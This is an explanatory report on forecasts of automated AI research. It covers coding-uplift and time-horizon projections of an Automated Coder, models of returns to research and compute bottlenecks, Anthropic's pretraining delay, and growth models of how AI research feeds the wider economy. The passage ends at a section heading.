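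The model originally relied on METR's time horizons. It assumed a horizon that an Automated Coder would need, estimated how much effective compute that would take, and projected when a company would have it. But nobody knows how long the horizon must be. At a doubling time of 129 days, requiring tasks ten times as long delays the projected date by 14 months. Forecasters also disagree about how much the doubling time will shorten as horizons grow.

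In an update for the second quarter of 2026, the group therefore added two other methods. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group prefers the other, which uses coding uplift. In its simplest form, this assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals:

months to milestone = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

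Here *u* is today's coding uplift, *U* is the uplift at the milestone, and *D* is the doubling time in months. Subtracting one leaves only the extra work due to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, used a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The extra work must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

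| Assumption | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Milestone requires an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The choice of milestone matters little here, since raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters far more, but researchers have struggled to measure it. The estimate of 4 is the average answer in Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey, while 1.04 and 1.2 are the ends of the range in METR's disrupted follow-up trial. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between such sources.

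The doubling time also comes from staff surveys. Anthropic's employees put their coding uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. Employees may well exaggerate, but the growth rate is still right if they always exaggerate by the same proportion. It would be too high if their enthusiasm for AI had grown along with its abilities.

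The full model allows for changes in staffing, computing power and the research speed-up itself. The update also corrected an error in how the model used time horizons. Earlier versions assumed that people had achieved current progress without AI's help. They therefore underestimated how fast effective compute was growing, and so how much of it each increase in the time horizon had required. This made the forecast dates too early.

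Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland pushed their forecast dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026. The second-quarter update moved the dates slightly earlier still, mainly because of the new methods. The group also estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates. But all three methods extend recent trends in AI progress, so a slowdown could make them all wrong.

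The published forecasts also include manual adjustments. For Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for obstacles the model might miss. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model's forecast for a slightly stronger milestone, moving it from late 2028 to 2030. He still thinks the later date looks better.

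All these dates assume that AI advances as fast as technically possible. A government that restricted training, or companies that agreed to slow down, could delay the milestone without proving the forecast wrong. The update also came before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Cotra thinks points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected.

### Extending the index of AI-led work

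Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates directly from Anthropic's own figures. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

The forecast date again depends heavily on the choice of curve. If we take the February figure as 1%, a straight line from there through August's 26% reaches 90% in late 2027. Extending the same two points in log-odds gives 90% as early as February 2027. There is little evidence for either curve, and the remaining work may be harder than the work Claude already leads. A laboratory at 90% would still depend on people for the other 10%. If people did that part at their old speed, research would be at most ten times faster, even if AI did its share instantly.

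### Experts' forecasts and laboratories' targets

In METR's 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration. METR defined this as a two-year period, ending before 2029, in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

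The respondents then said how various test results would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed people on month-long open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would hardly move, at 20.5%. If AI beat people at day-long research tasks, neither group's forecasts would change much, because many respondents already expected that by 2027. The experts thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

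The percentages are rough because the survey had only 18 respondents. METR's estimate for Anthropic should probably raise them, since a doubling at one company had already happened by October 2026. That still falls short of the survey's event, which requires progress to average three times its old rate for two years. For those two years to end before 2029, they would have to begin by the start of 2027, so progress would need to speed up almost immediately. The Anthropic figure also measures scores on an index rather than effective compute.

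Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although the lowest results from its alternative analyses are not.

According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, OpenAI's Sam Altman expects his company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Neither date has passed, and both forecasts will be hard to check without an agreed definition of an automated researcher. The term could mean an AI that completes a project from a researcher's instructions or one that runs a whole research programme.

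A prediction about coding is easier to check. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. At Anthropic itself, the reported share had passed 80% by May 2026 and passed 90% that September. He was right that the share would rise, but it reached 90% a year after the latest date he gave, even at a company with unusually good access to AI and strong reasons to use it.

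## Testing whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual work, would lead to an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

But machines can keep improving in this way without progress speeding up. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% better, the next improvement is 25%, the one after that 12.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none is ever 2.4 times as good as the first. To predict whether automated research would speed up or slow down, a forecaster has to estimate how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much extra research better AI can do.

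### An equation for the growth of ideas

Most models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it gives the speed at which researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is its productivity. The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, a gain that developers can make only once.

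Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = *δ* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If *β* is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more researchers to keep up a steady pace of improvement.

Automation lets *L* grow along with *A*. If AI needs half as much computing power to do the same work, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. With AI doing all the research and computing power fixed, *L* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). The result depends on the *return to research*, *r* = *λ*/*β*. In these examples *λ* is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months:

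| Outcome | Return to research | *β* | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 0.8 | 1.0 | 21 months |
| Steady | 1.0 | 0.8 | 6 months |
| Accelerating | 1.33 | 0.6 | 1.7 months |

AI does all the research in every row, so full automation is not enough for acceleration.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that this simple version describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Companies could use better algorithms to train smarter AI researchers instead of running more of them. Modellers often assume that both uses have the same effect on research, although nobody has shown this. Ord suggests treating the simple version as something like a lower bound.

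### Testing the loop with today's AI

People still do much of AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed doesn't answer this, because computing power was still growing. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if:

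return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort each triple every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

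They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). If better algorithms help as much as extra compute, the third term is 6.5, and tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

There is almost no direct evidence on the second term, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be:

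1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Research effort must therefore rise by about 15% for each extra point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison with what has happened, they note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear uplift. They then take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026:

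ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

The product is well below 1. At this rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only 48%, but research effort would have to double just to keep progress steady.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because staff estimated their own uplift. The figure also applies only to labour, which is one input to research. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a fourfold uplift doubles the effort, and the product falls to 0.28.

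However, 0.087 is an average over 16 points, and the response has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If all the uplift had come from the last eight points, the recent response would be 0.17 and the product 1.1, which is above the threshold.

Later estimates of uplift can be put into the same sum. Cotra's estimate for autumn 2026 was about ten, and Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. The table changes the original calculation in one or two ways at a time:

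| Assumption | Product |
|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points | 0.56 |
| Tenfold uplift over 16 points | 0.94 |
| Twelvefold uplift over 16 points | 1.01 |
| Tenfold uplift over 20 points | 0.75 |
| Tenfold uplift over 16 points, labour half of research effort | 0.47 |
| Fourfold uplift, efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Fourfold uplift, efficiency growing tenfold a year | 1.18 |

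The newest models probably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the results for tenfold and twelvefold uplift. Cotra also assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that estimate implies a result closer to 0.47. The last two rows use different published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and that difference alone changes the answer.

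We can also estimate the second term from spending. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a point of capability relative to running more copies. A 2023 study of that trade-off implies that this relative value is 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would then have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI. No company publishes this share, and the 2023 study predates today's AI agents, but the calculation suggests that a high uplift in coding could still leave the loop well below 1.

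Even if the product is above 1, it might not stay there. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on, the others start to limit progress. Suppose two steps each use half the computing power in a training run. Making one of them ten times more efficient cuts the total by 45%, but further improvements to that step can save at most another 5% of the original total. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

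### The case for an explosion

The low result for today's AI doesn't rule out an explosion later, because research effort should respond more strongly to efficiency gains as AI takes over more of the work. In the simple model, once research is fully automated, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so whether an explosion occurs depends only on the return to research.

Tadepalli compares several estimates of this return. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put it between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues used data on computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied several fields.

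| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Three of the four central values are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes fading.

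Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast an explosion might go. Averaged across three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

An average *λ* of 1.40 is suspicious, because it means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Jones's model normally limits *λ* to 1. Lowering it to 1 while keeping the same return of about 1.4 lengthens the wait to about 23 months. The explosion still happens, but the date depends on the separate values of *λ* and *β* as well as their ratio.

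The estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly over the period they cover, so some of the gains attributed to algorithms may have come from more computing power. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make the estimated return too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, and the result depends on how broadly they define the field.

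The number of AI researchers would also jump as soon as AI research was fully automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that there would be at least millions, based on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test, AI used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would provide 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or between 2 million and 200 million if the figure is off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate covers labour but not the machines needed for experiments.

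### Two conditions instead of one

Simple models treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates *efficiency*, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both must improve fast enough for research to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving capability alone leaves a fixed amount of computing power to cover more and more tasks.

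The efficiency condition is close to the limit. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms, this gives a return of:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon puts about 60% of the remaining work within AI's reach. If people still had to do 50% of research, one doubling would cut that share to 20%. Only 46% of the growth in horizons counts, because the rest came from extra computing power, which the model holds fixed. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the required 1.

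Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Capability alone was sufficient in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges used.

The growth of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, while the other five inputs together account for 24%. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's 2.5-fold figure combines four sources, and the one that most directly measures the cost of running AI gives 3.2-fold. Using that source alone would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to 1.36. Forecasters would learn more about whether automated research would accelerate from better data on running costs than from another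 update to METR's trend.

### Computing power for experiments

Neither Tadepalli's model nor the simple one includes the computing power that researchers need to test ideas. A laboratory with a million AI researchers but no additional computers for experiments might gain very little.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether research labour can replace computing power. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so changes in the companies' mix of the two should show how easily one replaces the other.

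Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 2.58, which makes the two substitutes. However, a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the newest models, and the cost of an experiment that size has risen faster than pay. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity fell to about zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

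We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The main result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. Another method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just inside the range for complements.

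People who expect an explosion reply that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size test. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the bottleneck. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests. More efficient algorithms don't help either if they make experiments and full-size training cheaper by the same proportion, since the company can still afford only the same number of full-size experiments.

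Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Randomly assigning teams different amounts of each would be a better test, but it would be expensive.

### Gains that need larger models

Some algorithms save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. An intelligence explosion with a fixed amount of computing power might benefit less from these algorithms, because it could not rely on ever larger runs.

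In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the efficiency growth that many later calculations use, and found such effects negligible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues disagree in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one by one from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Adding innovations studied by other researchers still explained less than a hundredfold gain.

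Much of the difference comes from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In small experiments, the transformer was 8 to 29 times more efficient than the LSTM, depending on the performance required, and its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the size of models trained in 2017. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better way of balancing model size against data together account for 88% of the gains by 2023 that they could explain.

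If this is right, estimates of the return to research are too high for a world in which computing power stops growing. But this evidence is limited too, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the figures for 2023 are extrapolations.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but they attribute this to companies buying more computing power every year and looking for algorithms that would make good use of it. Researchers with a fixed supply would look for different algorithms, as university laboratories already do. The size of the fixed supply also matters. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), if gains depend on scale, better algorithms may add much more capability at a large computing budget than at a small one. A leading company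 would start with one of the largest computing budgets in the world, so results from tiny models may understate what it could achieve.

### Data, retraining and human judgement

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. The same method suits much of AI research, where an agent can change an algorithm and measure the result. It suits biology less well because experiments are slow and noisy.

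But gains can stall even when they are easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The experiment covered one task and one set of agents, but it suggests that the return to AI labour may fall faster than estimates based on human researchers imply.

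Training a new model also takes time, and some runs last three months or more. Ord calls the time it takes to go around the loop once the *generation time*, and shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Growth can still accelerate if the generation time is fixed. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as good as the one before. Capability then rises 1,024-fold in a year but remains finite at every date.

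Retraining time is a bigger problem for the calculation by Chan and colleagues, which leaves it out. Once progress is ten times as fast as today, the field would advance as much during a three-month training run as it now does in two and a half years, so the model would be far out of date before it was finished. Developers could shorten the runs or keep improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

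Human judgement could also hold research back if people still have to choose which projects to pursue. By Amdahl's law, if people must do 20% of the work at their old speed, research can be at most five times as fast. This limit assumes a fixed mix of tasks. Tadepalli's model allows some substitution between tasks, with an elasticity of 0.61, which raises the limit to about 62 times for the same 20%. The limit keeps rising as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

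Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek reach a similar conclusion with a model that includes both software and hardware, in which fast enough automation can trigger an explosion even though some tasks remain difficult. This reply's weak point is its assumption that tasks become automatable in order of length. Choosing a research direction, for example, may take an expert an hour and still be harder for AI than a month of programming.

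### What a deliberate delay would change

Companies can also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

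Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough" in the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

Jones's equation suggests that the postponement may delay later capabilities by much less than six weeks. If all research stopped for six weeks and then resumed with the same people and machines, every later date would move by six weeks, whether progress was slowing or accelerating. If research continued at half speed during those six weeks, the dates would move by three weeks. Anthropic postponed one large training run while its smaller-scale research continued, so the run can start in January with better algorithms than it would have had in November. Rival companies are also still working, and one could reach a dangerous capability first.

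A short delay can still be useful if the company spends the time on security, but it doesn't change the returns to research. A loop that would have accelerated without the delay will therefore accelerate after it. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that this probably requires an international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

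Tadepalli considers a policy that would lower the efficiency return itself. At the baseline estimate of 1.07, a cut of about 6% would prevent self-sustaining acceleration in the model, however fast capability improved. But the plausible range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. No restriction is necessary at the low end, while regulators would have to cut the return by 60% at the high end, and they can't yet measure it well enough to know where in that range it falls.

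## Tracing automated AI research through to the wider economy

Faster AI research affects the rest of the economy only when better AI reaches people who produce something else. It can do so by three routes:

- *More tasks.* Better AI can do work that earlier models couldn't, so firms that adopt it produce more at the same cost.
- *Other research.* AI helps people design chips, drugs and materials, which can raise productivity even in firms that never use AI themselves.
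- *More money.* Higher output pays for more computing power and produces more data, and developers use both to train better AI.

These routes work at different speeds. A company can release a new model overnight, but a drug needs years of trials and a data centre takes a year or two to build. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect the loop through the wider economy to be slower than the loop inside AI research.

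### Research fields that speed one another up

A forecaster who studies only AI research can miss explosive growth that depends on several fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. But in each sector, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Growth becomes explosive if the feedback between sectors and the feedback from higher research spending are together strong enough to outweigh this increasing difficulty.

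To state the condition in symbols, let *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on be the levels of technology in each sector, along with anything else that builds up over time, such as computing power. For each pair, a forecaster estimates an elasticity:

*M*ᵢⱼ = percentage change in the yearly progress of *X*ᵢ when *X*ⱼ rises by 1%

These numbers form a table, or matrix, called *M*. Its *dominant eigenvalue*, written *ρ*(*M*), is a single number for the strength of all the loops together. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result, progress keeps accelerating if

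*ρ*(*M*) > 1

An invented example has two sectors, software and chips. In either sector alone, raising the level of technology by 10% speeds up yearly progress by 7%. Because progress rises by a smaller percentage than the level of technology, the growth rate falls and both feedback loops fade.

Now suppose that 10% better software also speeds up chip research by 4%, and 10% better chips do the same for software research:

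| Yearly progress in | Software 10% better | Chips 10% better | Both 10% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | +7% | +4% | +11% |
| Chips | +4% | +7% | +11% |

When both sectors improve by 10%, yearly progress in each rises by 11%, so growth accelerates. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, although each sector's own feedback loop has a strength of only 0.7.

Two sectors that would each fade alone can grow explosively together when the product of their cross-effects exceeds the product of their shortfalls from 1. Here the cross-effects give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is more than the 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 from the shortfalls, so growth is explosive. If chip research responded only half as strongly to software, the first product would be 0.08 and growth would fade. Whether a forecast shows fading or explosive growth can therefore depend on a link between sectors that nobody has measured well.

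### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When software research was fully automated and the other sectors were 5% automated, the model reached a singularity within six years. In growth models, a *singularity* is a date at which output would become infinite. Output can't become infinite in reality, so the date is better read as the point by which growth has become too fast for the model to describe.

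This simulation takes the full automation of software research as an input, so a forecaster who wants a calendar date has to add the six years to a separate estimate of when that automation will happen.

The 5% sounds small, and how much it matters depends on whether research tasks are complements. Suppose AI does 5% of the work in chip research and AI labour then grows 1,000-fold. In a common simple formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, total research effort rises by 41%:

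1,000^0.05 = 1.41

Effort would keep rising without limit as AI labour increased. But if the elasticity is 0.5, even infinite AI labour on that 5% raises total effort by only about 5%, because the other 95% of the work limits the total.

AI would have to take over more of the remaining work to get past that limit. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". The six-year figure therefore doesn't apply if AI masters software research but automation elsewhere stops at 5% and tasks are strong complements.

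### When AI pays for its own computing power

The third route, through money, can also combine with the loop inside AI research. In the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, the strengths of the loops add up. Leaving out data and the computing power used for research, acceleration requires

research loop + spending loop > 1

Their inputs and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported imply a strength of 0.56 for the research loop. The spending loop's strength is the response of money to capability multiplied by the response of capability to training compute. The response of capability to training compute is again 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

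The response of money to capability depends on whose money it is, because Cunningham and colleagues allow output to mean either a single AI company's revenue or a country's GDP. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue rose about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which gives:

(ln 10 / 15) × 6.5 = 1.0

For GDP, suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to output while the index rises by ten points a year:

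(0.005 / 10) × 6.5 = 0.003

By this rough calculation, the spending loop is at the threshold for a leading AI company and almost absent for the economy as a whole. The company's figure of 1.0 is probably too high, since some of the revenue came from finding new customers and building better products around the models. If capability accounts for half of the revenue growth, the spending loop falls to 0.5. Adding the research loop brings the total to 1.06, so two loops that are each below the threshold could still exceed it together.

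A company can't keep this up indefinitely. If spending on computing power starts at 1% of GDP and triples every year, it reaches 81% of GDP after four years. Cunningham and colleagues call this the risk that "we 'run out of GDP'". Investors, who already finance most of AI companies' budgets, can bring the spending forward, but they can't provide more than the economy produces. Once spending reaches that limit, computing budgets can grow only as fast as GDP, and the much weaker GDP version of the loop applies unless AI has started to raise output substantially.

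### How the slowest tasks restrain growth

Whether AI can raise GDP that much depends on the tasks it can't do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks *weak links* and argue that they will keep growth slow for decades, even though automation drove most past productivity growth.

As in the model of Korinek and colleagues, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, but the tasks are stronger complements, with an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti divide growth in total factor productivity into two parts:

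productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, in percent a year, the figures are:

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. The gap in other sectors ranged from at least 3.2 points in agriculture to at least 9.5 in computers. These estimates are preliminary, and an earlier estimate of the minimum gap across sectors was 5 points.

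Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then. Machines would have become extremely good at those tasks, but the remaining tasks would have limited output.

The weakest part of the evidence is the measure of how much work firms have automated. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in different decades. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. A central result depends on these estimates. If firms actually automated tasks half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

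There is better evidence that tasks are complements. Computer chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share would have grown as they became cheaper.

### What unlimited AI could add

The same model gives the effect of making some tasks infinitely productive while everything else stays the same:

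output after / output before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of GDP spent on those tasks and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti apply it to software, which is about 2% of GDP, and to cognitive work, which they take to be about a third:

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
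| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

With an elasticity (*σ*) of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only about a fifth larger. With 0.75, output would more than triple, and with 1 or more, it could grow without limit. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because studies of how easily firms switch between workers and machines usually find values below 1, and in their model those values are an upper limit for *σ*. But few of those studies cover anything like AI that can do most office work, and the result depends heavily on the elasticity chosen.

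Automating more tasks raises the limit on output but doesn't remove it. If machines did 95% of tasks with infinite productivity and people always had to do the other 5%, output would be about 3.6 times as high at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%. One example of such a task, from Jones and Tonetti, is helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

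If machines can eventually do every task, growth no longer depends on the number of workers. Suppose a fully automated economy invests 20% of its output, needs $2.50 of machines for each dollar of yearly output, and loses 5% of its machines to wear each year:

0.20 / 2.5 − 0.05 = 3% growth

If machines improve until $1 of them produces $1 a year, the same investment gives 15% growth, and further improvements raise it again.

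### Two projections for the next fifty years

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to project growth. Society spends part of its output on research, which produces new ideas that make machines better at their tasks. Firms then automate more of the work, and the higher output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel and run the model with two sets of numbers.

In the version based on private business, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the version based on the computer industry, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

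The strength of the flywheel can be approximated from a few figures. With *σ* = 0.3, growth eventually explodes if this number is above 1:

(people's improvement + 1.43 × share of remaining human tasks automated each year) / growth rate of output

For private business, the values are 0.5%, 1.7% and 3%. The approximation then gives 0.98, and the full calculation gives 0.95. Raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.8% would put the approximation above the threshold of 1. For computers, with 4% of the remaining tasks automated each year, the result is about 2.

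This makes the model a poor guide to whether growth will ever become explosive. It is more useful for timing, because growth takes decades to become explosive even in the computer version, where the feedback loop is twice as strong as explosive growth requires. Until firms automate the last weak links, those tasks absorb a growing share of spending.

However, both versions assume that research consists of the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so in them AI can automate research no sooner than it automates making cars or cutting hair. If AI instead takes over software research first, as Davidson and colleagues assume, machines could improve faster than in either version. Weak links outside research would still slow the effect on output, but history would be a worse guide to how soon AI could remove them.

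### Why AI-assisted innovation adds so little by 2030

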